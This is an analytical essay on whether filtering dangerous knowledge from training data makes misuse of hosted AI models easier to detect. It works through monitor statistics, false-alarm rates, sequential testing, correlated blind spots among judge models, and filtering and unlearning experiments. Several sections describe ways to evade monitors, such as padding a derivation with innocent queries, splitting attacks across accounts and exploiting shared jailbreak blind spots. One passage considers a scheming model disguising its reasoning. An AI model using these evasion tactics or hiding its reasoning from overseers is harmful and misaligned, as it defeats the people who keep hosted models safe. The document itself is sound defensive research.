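# Longer hazardous derivations and the detection of misuse on hosted AI models

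## The argument and what it assumes

Pretraining data filtering means removing documents on a dangerous subject, such as making biological weapons, from the text used to train an AI model. The model then cannot recite the missing knowledge, but a capable model may still work it out from general science, which is a standing objection to filtering. One reply is that working something out takes longer than remembering it, and the developer can monitor the process when the model runs on the developer's servers. This reply does not apply to models that run on other people's computers, where nobody is in a position to monitor them.

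### Models, filters and monitors

A language model consists of its parameters, or weights, which are the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A hosted model runs on its provider's servers, and users reach it through an app or an API, which lets a customer's software send requests. The provider can therefore read, store or block every prompt and reply. An open-weight model can be downloaded by anybody and run on their own hardware. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), a large public experiment on filtering, notes that hosting keeps the weights secure and allows monitoring of inputs and outputs, while anyone with a copy of an open model can modify it at will. EleutherAI's plain-language post about the paper adds that refusals and input filters are plausible safeguards only where users must go through an interface that the developer monitors.

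A model picks up most of its knowledge in pretraining, the first and longest stage of training, from hundreds of millions of documents. Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog describes the basic form of filtering, in which a classifier scores each document for harmfulness, the developer removes those that score above a threshold, and the model trains from scratch on the rest. O'Brien and colleagues saved computing time by searching for keywords first and sending only documents with two or more suspect terms to the classifier. Refusal training instead teaches a model to decline certain requests but leaves the knowledge in the weights, and a little further training can make it accessible again. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, filtering seems to work better on broad domains of knowledge than on narrow behaviours.

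Providers also use classifiers once a hosted model is in service. These are separate models that score a prompt, a reply or a whole conversation for signs of misuse. Account-level monitoring combines evidence from many queries and sessions to assess the user, so twenty mildly odd questions can count for more than a single alarming one. Know-your-customer checks (KYC, a term from banking) establish who a user is before the provider grants access. Without them, someone who loses one account can open another. The provider can also inspect the reasoning chain, which is the text a model generates while working towards an answer. Providers often hide this text from users.

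*Capability Control Should be a Separate Goal From Alignment* (2026), a position paper, sorts such measures into three layers: the training data, the training process, and the system around the finished model, including its input and output filters. The argument about longer derivations links the first and third layers, because it holds that a gap in the training data makes misuse easier for the surrounding system to detect.

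### Recalling and deriving

Suppose a developer removes from the training text every statement of how long Mars takes to go round the Sun. The model still has Kepler's third law, which relates a planet's period to its distance from the Sun. With the period T in Earth years and the distance a in multiples of the Earth's own distance, the law is

T² = a³, and therefore T = a^1.5.

Mars orbits at a = 1.524. Raising 1.524 to the power 1.5 gives about 1.881 years, and multiplying by 365.25 gives about 687 days. This recovers the missing number, but it takes a few lines of working that a model with the number in memory would have skipped.

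A more thorough developer might also remove the distance, but the model may still have learned that the Earth overtakes Mars about every 780 days. The period can be calculated from that, since 1/T = 1/365.25 − 1/780, with T now in days, again gives about 687. Removing one fact leaves other derivations possible, and the filter's designer has to anticipate all of them.

No simple law ties Mars's axial tilt, about 25 degrees, to the planet's distance or period. The tilt is a product of the planet's history, and somebody had to measure it. A model that never read the figure can't derive it, however long it reasons, and has to look it up or get it from the user. According to the discussion around *The case for unlearning that removes information from LLM weights*, some interpretability researchers think a related distinction exists inside the network, with arbitrary facts, for which no rule of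 thumb helps, held in different circuits from those that support skills.

Some dangerous knowledge follows from principles, and some can be learned only through long experiment. The detection argument applies to knowledge that a model can reconstruct, but only at length. If the answer takes one line to derive, filtering barely hinders an attacker. If reasoning cannot reach the answer, filtering is enough to stop the model from producing it, and a monitor is needed only against someone who brings the information in from outside. The range of knowledge that requires a long derivation depends on the model and shifts as models improve, since a stronger model may reach in a few steps what a weaker one reached in hundreds or never.

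### Five premises

The argument goes through only if all of the following hold.

1. Filtering removes the stored answer. If enough traces survive in the remaining documents, the model recalls the answer as before and has nothing to derive. *Experiments on filtering and whether it lengthens the path* tests this.
2. Rebuilding the answer takes more queries, or more reasoning, than recalling it would have taken. The section on filtering experiments also looks for measurements of the added length.
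3. The provider can observe the extra steps. Hosting makes this possible without guaranteeing it. Under zero data retention the provider does not store prompts and replies, and a reseller relay passes many customers' requests through its own accounts, so that the provider cannot tell the customers apart. *What identity checks and data retention add* deals with both, and *Open-weight models, where nobody observes the attempts* with the case in which observation is impossible.
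4. The extra steps carry evidence that separates misuse from ordinary work. A monitor that flags every biologist is useless, so the false positive rate matters: the share of innocent queries, conversations or users (three different quantities) that it flags. *What probability theory says about many small chances of detection* gives the mathematics, and *Experiments on monitors that watch whole conversations* the tests.
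5. The provider can act before the user finishes the derivation. The time available is the detection window, which runs from the first observable sign of misuse to the point where the user has what they wanted. *What providers have seen in real use* bears on this.

The premise about length conflates two cases that pose different monitoring problems. When a user spreads a derivation over two hundred queries, account-level monitoring has two hundred opportunities to detect misuse, probably over days. If the model instead completes the derivation in a single reasoning chain, the provider has only one query to inspect. The text is long, and the provider has very little time to judge it, because it must do so while the model is still generating the chain, or at least before the answer goes out. The more work a model can do on one instruction, the more the argument depends on monitoring the chain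 and the less it depends on patterns of use.

A user can also avoid derivation altogether by pasting a paper into the prompt or having the model search the web, which may take only one query. O'Brien and colleagues found that filtered models can use dangerous information supplied this way. But a pasted paper contains dangerous vocabulary, which a classifier can probably detect more easily than a series of innocent-looking steps.

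The fourth premise seems the most doubtful of the five because the individual steps look innocent. The Kepler calculation above, for example, would look like homework. Someone using an unfiltered model may have to name the dangerous thing, whereas someone leading a filtered model through a derivation can ask about general science without stating the purpose. Filtering could therefore replace one conspicuous query with many inconspicuous ones. Whether the provider benefits depends on how much evidence of misuse each smaller step still carries, which can't be determined from the number of steps alone.

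A separate objection, that filtering is redundant alongside monitoring, would succeed if monitors were perfect. A provider needs monitors anyway to stop a model from using dangerous knowledge it finds on the web, and monitors good enough for that would also stop it from using knowledge in its weights. But real monitors miss things, and the claim at issue is that filtering gives an unreliable monitor more opportunities to detect misuse. If the claim is right, filtering helps most when a provider's monitoring is mediocre and helps little when it is excellent or absent.

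### Where the argument comes from

Parts of the argument are easier to find than the whole argument. *On excluding dangerous information from training*, a forum post mostly about offensive cybersecurity, proposed leaving dangerous information out of frontier models. A model without it would have to acquire the information itself, for example through the internet, or be capable enough to invent it. The post predicts that both abilities will arrive later than other sources of danger, and it presents this delay as the benefit. It treats rederivation as a question of ability and does not mention that somebody might notice the attempt.

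When GPT-4 and Claude 2 were current, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, proposed a scheme centred on monitoring. He imagines a small group of non-experts who want to build a biological weapon and need the equivalent of many hours of expert advice, which he takes to mean at least hundreds of queries and possibly thousands. The provider first removes biology data, particularly synthetic biology and virology, from the training of its general model and verifies that the model is weak at biology. Customers who need biology send their requests to a separate address, or endpoint, which serves a version of the model that the provider has trained further on the excluded data.

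Users must provide identification such as a passport to access this endpoint, which makes second accounts hard to get and prosecution possible. Queries there cost more, perhaps five times as much, which discourages casual use and pays for the supervision. Several monitoring models check the traffic. Some might see only the prompt and some only the reply, or a random paraphrase, so that a jailbreak (a prompt built to defeat safeguards) that fools one of them may not fool the others. The monitors may also consider the user's earlier queries and stated reasons for access. Human specialists then audit the most suspicious cases. If the provider finds evidence of bioterrorism, it permanently bans the user and refers them to the FBI. It also bans users when it finds evidence of attempted jailbreaking. Greenblatt argues that no single check has to be very reliable, because the user needs many queries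 to succeed and the provider needs to catch only one.

Greenblatt's scheme includes filtering, monitoring and a long series of queries, but it does not make the detection argument. The series is long because the task needs a lot of advice, and it would be just as long if the provider had filtered nothing. The closely monitored model is also the one that has the biology knowledge. Filtering removes dangerous knowledge from the general model so that the provider can concentrate costly checks on a small group of identified users. Greenblatt acknowledges that very good answers to somewhere between 1 and 30 queries might be dangerous by themselves, though he thinks this probably would not help much with bioterrorism. For cybercrime he drops the separate endpoint, because the main model will probably have the relevant skills regardless. He also grants that none of this helps with models that people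 can download.

Later technical work has made the vetted version easier to build. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, report that a developer could train dual-use content (material with both legitimate and harmful applications) back into a filtered model fairly efficiently, while an adversary would still find it quite expensive. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) points to a technique that confines the sensitive knowledge to a small subset of parameters during training. The developer can then remove those parameters from the general model and keep them in a version for trusted users. O'Brien and colleagues suggest leaving the model filtered and giving only trusted users' sessions access to a database of dual-use documents. They argue for filtering hosted models because input classifiers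 will sometimes fail, and a model that lacks the knowledge is still a safeguard when they do. In this argument, filtering is a backup for the classifiers and does not help them detect misuse.

The closest statement of the detection argument comes from research on unlearning, the attempt to remove knowledge from a model after training. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) address the worry that a capable model might rederive what it has lost. They reply that reasoning about a field is harder without knowledge of it, and that there will likely be a period when models are dangerous enough to justify unlearning but too weak to rederive what is missing. They also say that if a dangerous capability requires more reasoning or tool use, its use becomes easier to detect. That single sentence covers both the added length and the chance to observe it, but the paper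 reports no experiment to support it.

Lee returns to this point in *Bitter Lessons from Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, applying it to a model with a secret goal of its own, such as infiltrating safety research. He argues that people will catch such a model more easily if it has to reason its way to details it was never taught, as long as models continue to reason in natural language. The same condition applies to human misuse. A scheming model might disguise its own reasoning, while a human misuser normally cannot edit a hosted model's reasoning but can choose how to split the problem into questions and how many accounts to ask them from.

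No published text seems to set out all five premises together. The argument as stated here combines Greenblatt's monitoring scheme, the proposals to exclude dangerous data, and Lee and colleagues' remark about detection. That remark leaves open whether the extra reasoning would look different from a student's or a vaccine researcher's, and whether a provider would recognise it in time.

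## What probability theory says about many small chances of detection

A monitor that misses most hazardous queries can still catch most attackers if each attacker has to send many such queries. How well this works depends mainly on how many innocent people it flags and whether its misses are independent.

### The chance of at least one flag

Suppose a monitor flags each of an attacker's queries with probability p, and the outcome for one query has no bearing on the next. The monitor then misses a single query with probability 1 − p, two in a row with probability (1 − p)², and all n with probability (1 − p)^n. The chance of at least one flag is therefore

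1 − (1 − p)^n.

Greenblatt (2024), in *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs*, uses this to argue that his scheme can tolerate weak monitors. For illustration, he supposes that specialists can audit the most suspicious 0.1% of queries to the biology endpoint, that each of an attacker's queries has a 5% chance of falling in that group, and that the attack takes 100 queries. Since 0.95^100 is about 0.006, the provider catches the attacker about 99.4% of the time, even though the monitor misses 95% of hazardous queries.

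The same monitor catches about 5% of attackers who need only one query, 40% of those who need 10, 79% of those who need 30, and 99.996% of those who need 200. Filtering that lengthens a task from 10 queries to 100 would therefore make this monitor much more likely to catch an attacker, but going from 100 to 1,000 would add little unless there are many attackers.

This comparison holds p fixed while n grows, but filtering may well change both. For small p, the chance of at least one flag is close to 1 − e^(−np), so it depends mainly on np, the expected number of flags. Ten queries with a 5% chance of a flag each give an expected 0.5 flags. If filtering stretches the task to 100 queries but makes each look so ordinary that the monitor flags only 0.5% of them, the expected number is still 0.5, and the chance of detection is 39% instead of 40%. Filtering can even make detection less likely. Suppose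 an unfiltered model would answer one direct question, which the monitor flags 90% of the time. If the filtered model needs 100 steps, the monitor has to flag at least 2.3% of them to keep the chance of detection at 90%.

A human auditor must also recognise a flagged query as misuse before the attacker is caught. If auditors recognise only half of the attacker's flagged queries, the effective p falls from 5% to 2.5%, and detection over 100 queries falls to 92%. Delays in auditing also matter. If the attacker can send 20 more queries before the auditor decides, only the first 80 of the 100 count. At p = 5%, that still gives a 98% chance of detection, but an attacker who needs only ten queries will have finished before the auditor decides. Greenblatt suggests pausing users who have many queries awaiting audit. The formula also assumes that the attacker succeeds exactly at query n. In practice,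 each query may have its own chance of success, so the outcome depends on whether success or detection comes first (see *Open-weight models, where nobody observes the attempts*).

### Innocent users and base rates

Attackers are rare, so nearly all of the 0.1% of queries sent to audit are innocent, which makes the monitor's false positive rate about 0.1% per query. The rate per user is much higher because users send many queries. Someone who sends 100 innocent queries has a 1 − 0.999^100 = 9.5% chance of being flagged at least once. Among 100,000 such users, the monitor flags about 9,500, and a single attacker adds one to that number. Together these users send ten million queries, of which specialists have to read about 10,000. At five minutes each, they spend more than 800 hours reading to find, on average, five queries from the attacker.

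The base-rate fallacy is judging an alarm by the detector's accuracy while ignoring how rare the detected event is. Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, applied this to systems that detect break-ins on computer networks. In his example, a small installation logs a million records a day, of which 20 come from intrusions. Even if a detector recognises all 20, its false alarm rate must be as low as one in 100,000 records for two-thirds of its alarms to be real. At one in 1,000, the rate in Greenblatt's example, only about 2% are real. At one false alarm per 100,000 records, raising the detection rate from 70% to 100% increases the share of real alarms only from 58% to 67%. Axelsson concluded that false alarms, not misses, limit what such a system can do, and he expected that staff would soon learn to ignore it.

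False alarms also drive customers away if the provider acts on them. A commenter under *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* imagines a biology student who works on vaccines, sets off the monitor and gets a temporary ban. The student would switch to a competitor with weaker safeguards and might pay more for it.

The provider can instead demand more evidence before it acts. Suppose it ignores an account until the account has three flags. The chance of three or more flags is what remains after subtracting the chances of none, one and two:

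1 − (1 − p)^n − np(1 − p)^(n−1) − ½n(n − 1)p²(1 − p)^(n−2).

For an innocent user with 100 queries and p = 0.1%, this chance is 0.015%, so about 15 of the 100,000 remain under suspicion instead of 9,500, few enough for specialists to investigate properly. For an attacker with 100 queries and p = 5%, the chance is 88%, down from 99.4%. For an attacker who needs only ten queries, it is about 1%.

| Queries the attacker needs | At least one flag (p = 5%) | At least three flags (p = 5%) | p needed for a 99% chance of one flag |
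|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0% | 99% |
| 10 | 40% | 1% | 37% |
| 30 | 79% | 19% | 14% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 88% | 4.5% |
| 200 | 99.996% | 99.8% | 2.3% |

Longer derivations help detection most when the provider waits for several flags before acting. If each query has a 5% chance of being flagged, going from 10 queries to 100 makes detection about two and a half times as likely when one flag is enough, and more than seventy times as likely when the provider requires three. The provider can therefore require more flags, to spare innocent users, and still expect to catch an attacker who needs a long derivation. With a short derivation, there is too little evidence to tell an attacker from a biologist whose legitimate queries were flagged by chance. These gains depend on the extra steps being flagged at about the same rate as the original ones. If the rate falls to 0.5% per query as the derivation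 grows from 10 queries to 100, the three-flag rule catches the attacker 1.4% of the time, hardly more often than before.

### Counting clean queries too

A three-flag rule with no time limit disadvantages heavy users. At a false positive rate of 0.1% per query, someone who sends 1,000 innocent queries has an 8% chance of collecting three or more flags. The rule does not take into account their 997 or so clean queries, which are evidence of innocence.

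Sequential testing takes many small chances of detection into account. The method dates to Wald's *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (1945), and its early use was in quality control. After each observation, the tester divides its probability if the user were an attacker by its probability if the user were innocent, then adds the logarithm of the result to a running total, called the log-likelihood ratio. The tester acts when the total crosses an upper threshold, clears the user when it drops below a lower one, and otherwise waits for more data.

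*Fast Portscan Detection Using Sequential Hypothesis Testing* (Jung, Paxson and colleagues, 2004) applied the method to attackers who probe a network for vulnerable machines. These scanners don't know which machines exist, so most of their connections fail. In the model, an innocent visitor's connection succeeds 80% of the time and a scanner's 20%, so each failure multiplies the likelihood ratio by four and each success divides it by four. For a detection probability of 99% and a false alarm probability of 1%, the upper threshold is 0.99/0.01 = 99. Three failures in a row raise the ratio only to 64, but a fourth raises it to 256, which is above the threshold. On recorded traffic from two research laboratories, the algorithm typically needed four or five connection attempts to identify a scanner. Detection slows as scanners and innocent visitors become more alike. If scanners succeeded 40%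 of the time, the expected number of attempts would rise from 5.4 to 11.8.

With the numbers from Greenblatt's example, a flag is 50 times as likely to come from an attacker's query as from an innocent one, so it adds ln 50, or 3.91, to the score. A clean query subtracts about 0.05, so one flag outweighs about 78 clean queries. If the provider wants to catch 99% of attackers and wrongly accuse no more than 15 innocent users in 100,000, the upper threshold is ln(0.99/0.00015), or 8.79. Two flags are not enough to reach it, but three are if the user has sent no more than 58 clean queries alongside them. The test is therefore similar to the three-flag rule, except that clean queries gradually offset flags. An attacker reaches the threshold after roughly 60 queries on average, and one who needs only ten queries is about as safe as before.

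In this example, 92 clean queries in a row would reach the lower threshold. If the provider then stopped watching, an attacker could escape monitoring by first asking 92 homework questions. Hospitals have the same problem when monitoring surgeons, because a good record can mask a later decline. *Debate*, an article on monitoring surgical performance, describes a running score that returns to zero whenever it would otherwise turn negative. *Severe head injury in children*, a study of intensive care in England and Wales, uses the same method to avoid what it calls accumulated credit. With this method, however, every innocent user who stays long enough will eventually cross the upper threshold by chance, so the provider has to plan for a steady rate of false alarms.

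Even without credit, an attacker can pad a derivation with innocent questions. At these weights, the score tends to fall once there are more than about three innocent queries for each hazardous one. Jung and colleagues describe an extreme version, in which a scanner alternates between live and dead addresses so that the score moves up and down indefinitely without reaching either threshold. The one advantage of a plain count of flags is that padding does not help against it. The count may still be the worse choice against ordinary intruders. In the simulations in *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a rule that calculates how long to wait before acting on an alarm did better than "m-strike" policies, which include the three-flag rule.

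### When the monitor misses everything

All the figures so far treat each query as a fresh draw, but an attacker's queries have a lot in common. They come from the same person, pursue the same goal and may use the same jailbreak, so whatever got the first query past the monitor may work for the rest. Suppose that with probability q the monitor is blind to everything a given attacker sends, and that otherwise it flags each query with probability p. The chance of detection is then

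(1 − q) × [1 − (1 − p)^n],

which can't exceed 1 − q, however long the derivation.

Suppose a monitor never flags queries from 10% of attackers and has a 5% chance of flagging each query from the rest. The provider would then catch 89.5% of attackers over 100 queries each, and about 90% over 1,000. A tester who pooled the queries of many attackers would find that the monitor flags 4.5% of queries and, assuming independence, would predict that the provider catches 99% of attackers over 100 queries. The share that escapes would be 10.5%, about ten times the predicted 1%.

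The share of single queries a monitor flags does not determine how well it catches long derivations. If a monitor flags 5% of hazardous queries and its misses are independent, it catches 99.4% of attackers who each send 100 queries. If it flags 10% of the queries from half the attackers and none from the rest, the average is still 5%, but it catches only half the attackers. If it flags every query from one attacker in twenty and none from the rest, it catches 5% of attackers, however many queries each one sends.

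Greenblatt acknowledges that his scheme fails if a user can consistently get past all the monitors. He hopes to prevent this by running several different monitors and banning users before they have had much practice. To test the scheme, he would have a red team of biology and AI experts attack the system on the provider's behalf. The team would rehearse on open models or a mock-up, then try perhaps 50 varied bioterrorism queries. The scheme passes if the team is very likely to be caught. This is the right sort of test because it measures whole attempts, but each team gives only one observation of q, however many queries it sends. If ten independent teams are all caught, the true escape rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. To show that the rate is below 1%, the provider would need about 300 teams, all of them caught.

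Running several monitors lowers q only if they have different blind spots. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested software engineers' similar hope that programs written separately would fail independently. The engineer Jack Ganssle recounts that 27 programmers each wrote a version of a program from the same requirements, and a million tests of each version showed many failing in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected independence at the 99% confidence level.

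Language models that judge text have the same weakness. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports that three leading models from different providers, each 91–93% accurate, made the same error together 7.7 times as often as independence would predict. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), a panel of nine models was equivalent to about two independent ones. All nine were wrong on 51 items (5.1%), where independence predicted fewer than one. Voting could not have corrected those errors, so 5.1% is a rough analogue of q. Using monitors from several companies may not help much. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found stronger correlation between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found hardly any difference.

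These experiments used ordinary judging tasks where nobody was trying to fool the judges, so they don't give a value of q for misuse. An attacker who searches for shared blind spots could do more damage. But Greenblatt's monitors would read different texts, with some seeing only the reply or a paraphrase, and this might make their errors less correlated than using different models does. The provider would have to measure how often all the monitors fail together. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026), concurrent work by Chen proves that this rate cannot be determined from correlations between pairs of models.

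Monitors miss some misuse because of how they work. A monitor that sees one session at a time will miss a goal spread over many sessions, as *Magnet* (2026) found across several domains and model families. Accuracy on one kind of attack also doesn't reliably predict accuracy on another. In *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), one monitor was good at telling split-up tasks from ordinary work but performed close to chance on injection attacks. *Experiments on monitors that watch whole conversations* covers such measurements.

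Independence fails for innocent users too, which weakens the case for the three-flag rule. Suppose that 1,000 of the 100,000 innocent users are researchers in sensitive fields, and that the monitor flags 2% of their queries and 0.08% of everyone else's. The average stays at about 0.1%. But if each user sends 100 queries, the rule singles out about 330 innocent people instead of 15, and all but about eight are researchers. Jung and colleagues found this pattern in their portscan data. At the larger laboratory, 29 of the 33 false alarms were web crawlers and proxies, legitimate machines whose normal work resembles scanning. The provider could exempt known researchers, as Jung and colleagues suggest for machines that a network already deals with, but it would then need to know who its users are.

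### Many attackers and short attacks

If monitoring has a 0.6% chance of missing each attacker and 200 people make the attempt, about one gets through on average, and the chance that at least one does is roughly 70%. Greenblatt raises the objection that small miss rates add up across many attackers. He answers with a rule that the provider must either close the endpoint or make the monitoring substantially more reliable if more than three FBI investigations into attempted bioweapon construction with its models are open at once.

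The rule works well if misses are independent. Suppose the attackers come one after another and each investigation stays open. By the provider's fourth investigation, the chance that an attacker has already escaped is only 2%. With q = 10%, however, the chance is 36%, because attackers the monitor can't detect never trigger an investigation. The rule responds to the attackers the provider has caught, and there may be few of them because the monitor is poor. Splitting an attack over several accounts has a similar effect if the provider can't link them, since each account starts with no flags (see *What identity checks and data retention add*).

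The more serious objection is that an attacker may not need many queries. Greenblatt sets aside the case in which 1 to 30 very good answers are enough, but gives two examples of it in a footnote. The model might supply a strong overall idea, or it might act as a much better search engine and point to the right source online. He allows that disagreement about his scheme could depend on how much such answers help. At 30 queries, his monitor still catches 79% of attackers if the provider acts on a single flag, but only 19% if the provider waits for three.

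A commenter under *Managing catastrophic misuse without robust AIs* expects short attacks to become normal. The commenter cites AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, as already better than human experts, and argues that once models surpass people in weapons-related fields, a few queries that get through might be enough. States and other well-resourced attackers, who can simply hire experts today, would then have a reason to try. In the terms used above, n would fall and q would rise.

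Greenblatt agreed that this seems right but replied that it might happen only after AI had transformed the world, for example by making all human labour obsolete. He made an exception for systems that design viruses or proteins and do most of the work from start to finish. He hoped their use might be narrow enough for a person to screen every request, but he still found the prospect frightening. His reply depends on a forecast about the order of events, and he conceded that counting many weak signals does not work against short attacks.

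Detecting such attacks requires a higher p. To have a 99% chance of flagging at least one of ten hazardous queries, the monitor must recognise 37% of such queries, compared with 4.5% when there are a hundred. One way to raise p is to lower the threshold for suspicion. Greenblatt suggests that a provider which can audit only the most suspicious 0.2% of queries might still refuse the most suspicious 2%, or pass them to a weaker model. This stops more hazardous answers, but attackers learn which wordings fail and can keep trying until one succeeds, unless the provider notices the repeated attempts.

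Filtering would instead increase n, and the extra length would help detection most when attacks are short. A strong idea that the unfiltered model gives in one reply might take the filtered model a long series of exchanges. But a model with web access could still point to a source in one query.

The extra work may also take place within a single reply. Another commenter under the same post says that more complex tasks seem to require more intermediate outputs, which a monitor can inspect. The same formula could then be used with n counting reasoning steps instead of queries. But all the steps follow from one prompt, so a jailbreak that disguises the purpose at the start may disguise it throughout, and a hundred steps probably give the provider far fewer than a hundred independent chances to detect misuse.

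## Experiments on filtering and whether it lengthens the path

Filtering lengthens an attacker's path only if it removes the stored answer but leaves the model able to rebuild it with more work. Three studies compared models trained from scratch with and without text on a sensitive subject. They give good evidence that filtering lowers scores on questions about the subject, but none measured how much extra work a filtered model needs to reach an answer.

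### Text related to biological threats

O'Brien and colleagues trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens (word fragments) and tested them on WMDP-Bio, a set of four-option multiple-choice questions that specialists wrote as a harmless stand-in for knowledge about biological weapons. To build a keyword filter for the training data, they had another language model extract key terms from 24,453 documents on the same subjects. About 92% of pretraining documents passed the keyword search, and the strict version of the filter dropped the other 8%. A milder version differed only in the last stage of training, where a classifier restored suspect documents that it judged harmless, which cut the share removed in that stage from 9.4% to 5.0%. Running the classifier took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

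WMDP-Bio measures test-taking skill as well as knowledge. Always choosing the longest option scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. O'Brien and colleagues therefore discarded every question that three other models could answer from the options alone, which left 868. They also made a harder version with 1,076 questions, in which the model never sees the options side by side and the tester measures the probability the model assigns to each answer separately.

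The filtered models scored at about chance on the harder version. They did worse than the unfiltered model on the multiple-choice version, but better than models treated with circuit breaking, a technique applied after training that scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful text. Filtering did not noticeably lower scores for common sense, reading comprehension or general knowledge outside biology.

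For a small model and this kind of knowledge, the filter seems to have removed most of the stored answers. But the experiment could not have revealed a longer path, because the models could only recall an answer or guess. The researchers skipped the training that turns a raw model into a chatbot, scored one immediate answer per question, and stopped training once the unfiltered model got half of the original WMDP-Bio questions right.

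### Anthropic's filter for weapons text

*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's experiment in filtering information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons out of pretraining data. The researchers trained pairs of models, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data, and topped up the filtered data from a larger pool so that both models trained on the same number of documents. At the filtering threshold they chose, accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Random guessing scores 25%, so filtering removed a third of the model's above-chance accuracy (2.9 of 8.7 points). Performance on general knowledge, code and prose did not drop significantly.

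The filtered model therefore kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. Some of that may be test-taking skill, but if much of it is knowledge, an attacker could still get many answers by asking directly, without having to derive them. However, the unfiltered model was not far above chance, so the result is weak evidence of how filtering would affect a model that knows the subject well.

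A classifier's test results were a poor guide to how well it filtered training data. Chen and colleagues compared six kinds of classifier by F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines how much harmful text a classifier catches with how often its flags are right. On documents written by a language model, a large model following written instructions scored 0.96, and a much smaller one trained on labelled examples scored 0.94. But when they filtered training data with the small model and used the large one as a second check, the resulting model scored slightly higher on WMDP than one trained on unfiltered data. They suggest this happened because real training documents differ from the artificial ones in the classifier test.

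Filtering the training data can also leave a model with knowledge that ordinary questions would miss. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) examined Evo2-7B, a genome model whose developers filtered its training data. The researchers used 37 labelled examples to train a simple classifier to predict virulence from the model's internal activity. The classifier did 77% better than the best result from a general chat model of similar size. The researchers concluded that Evo2-7B had probably learned harmful knowledge despite the filter. They had no unfiltered version to compare it with, so the result doesn't show how much knowledge the filter removed.

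### Filtering tokens instead of documents

A document filter keeps or discards a whole text, even if only one sentence in it is sensitive. Rathi and Radford, in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. Their models were too small to show dangerous abilities, so they tried to remove medicine while keeping biology. In one variant, the model receives medical tokens as input but is not trained to predict them. In the other, a placeholder replaces those tokens.

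The researchers trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters and measured how well each predicted medical text. They then calculated how much computation an unfiltered model would have needed to predict it equally well. To match the largest model trained with placeholders, it would have needed less than 1/7,000 of the computation used to train that model. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. Both effects grew with model size. These ratios compare training computation, so they don't mean that a user would have to ask 7,000 times as many questions.

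The largest filtered models scored near chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in subjects outside biology and medicine. In free-text answers to common health questions, token filtering cut correctness to at most a tenth of the unfiltered model's score. One answer described bone cysts as a type of bacteria. These models gave wrong answers, sometimes in fluent and confident prose, rather than reaching the right ones by a longer route.

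Rathi and Radford caution that filtering could become less effective again in much larger models, though they did not observe this. A sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from just a few examples, whether the filter missed them or a search tool supplied them. GPT-2, an early language model, similarly learned basic French from stray phrases in training documents that had been selected for being in English. Filters will probably always miss some examples. The best token classifier in the study still disagreed with 11% of the reference labels, and deliberately adding a few more errors made filtering much less effective.

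Even so, Rathi and Radford think filtering would remain useful, and they give the detection argument as their reason. They write that an advanced model would need to reason considerably about the removed subject in its reasoning chain, which would give classifiers more information about the query and make them harder to jailbreak. This is the clearest published statement of the second premise, but it is a prediction about models much stronger than any they trained.

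They also found that a filtered model can recognise when a question belongs to the subject removed from its training data. A simple classifier applied to the model's internal activity separated medical from other text almost as well as it did for an unfiltered model. After the same refusal training, the model with placeholders declined medical questions twice as often as the unfiltered one, with no notable rise in refusals on other subjects. But filtered models distinguished poorly between neurology and infectious disease. A monitor that relied on a filtered model's internal activity might therefore recognise biology in general but have trouble separating its dangerous parts from its routine ones.

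### Scores and path lengths

A drop to chance on a benchmark doesn't show what would happen if someone kept working with the model. The model might never reach the answer, might need fifty exchanges, or might need only one if allowed to reason at length. The detection argument applies only if the model needs many exchanges. Scores can also change for reasons unrelated to knowledge. When O'Brien and colleagues added deliberately false biology documents to the training text, their filtered models often scored higher on the biothreat questions, perhaps because the documents helped the models exploit patterns in the test.

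No published study seems to have measured how many queries or reasoning tokens a filtered model needs to derive what an unfiltered version recalls. The closest evidence comes from unlearning in reasoning models, which write out a reasoning chain before they answer. In *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025) applied RMU, a standard method that pushes a model's internal representations of unwanted text towards random values, to two such models. They then asked the models WMDP questions and had another model judge whether the reasoning chains leaked. A chain counted as leaking if it supplied relevant knowledge, ruled out a wrong option, or pointed to the right one.

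| Model | Treatment | Correct answers | Leaking chains |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion parameters | None | 61.8% | 72.5% |
| 8 billion parameters | RMU | 30.7% | 19.7% |
| 8 billion parameters | RMU extended to reasoning | 30.9% | 1.0% |
| 14 billion parameters | None | 75.7% | 86.5% |
| 14 billion parameters | RMU | 30.6% | 31.2% |
| 14 billion parameters | RMU extended to reasoning | 30.7% | 0.0% |

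After ordinary RMU, the answers were not far above chance, but between a fifth and a third of the chains still contained something useful. This is encouraging for a provider that monitors chains, because a chain can contain evidence of misuse when the answer does not. However, anyone who can read the chain may get knowledge that is missing from the final answer.

Wang and colleagues' result is weaker evidence that missing knowledge lengthens reasoning. Both models had learned the material in training, and the unlearning method, RMU, only suppressed it, so the reasoning chains may show recall that RMU failed to block. A model that never read the material might not produce similar chains. Wang and colleagues don't compare the length of chains before and after unlearning, and they remark that answers in fields like biology often need little reasoning.

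The extended method in the table also trains the model not to produce revealing chains, and it keeps performance in mathematics close to the original. A provider should welcome this method if it removes the knowledge, but if it only keeps the knowledge out of the chain, the provider loses evidence of misuse while the risk remains. Wang and colleagues did not test whether attacks or further training bring the knowledge back.

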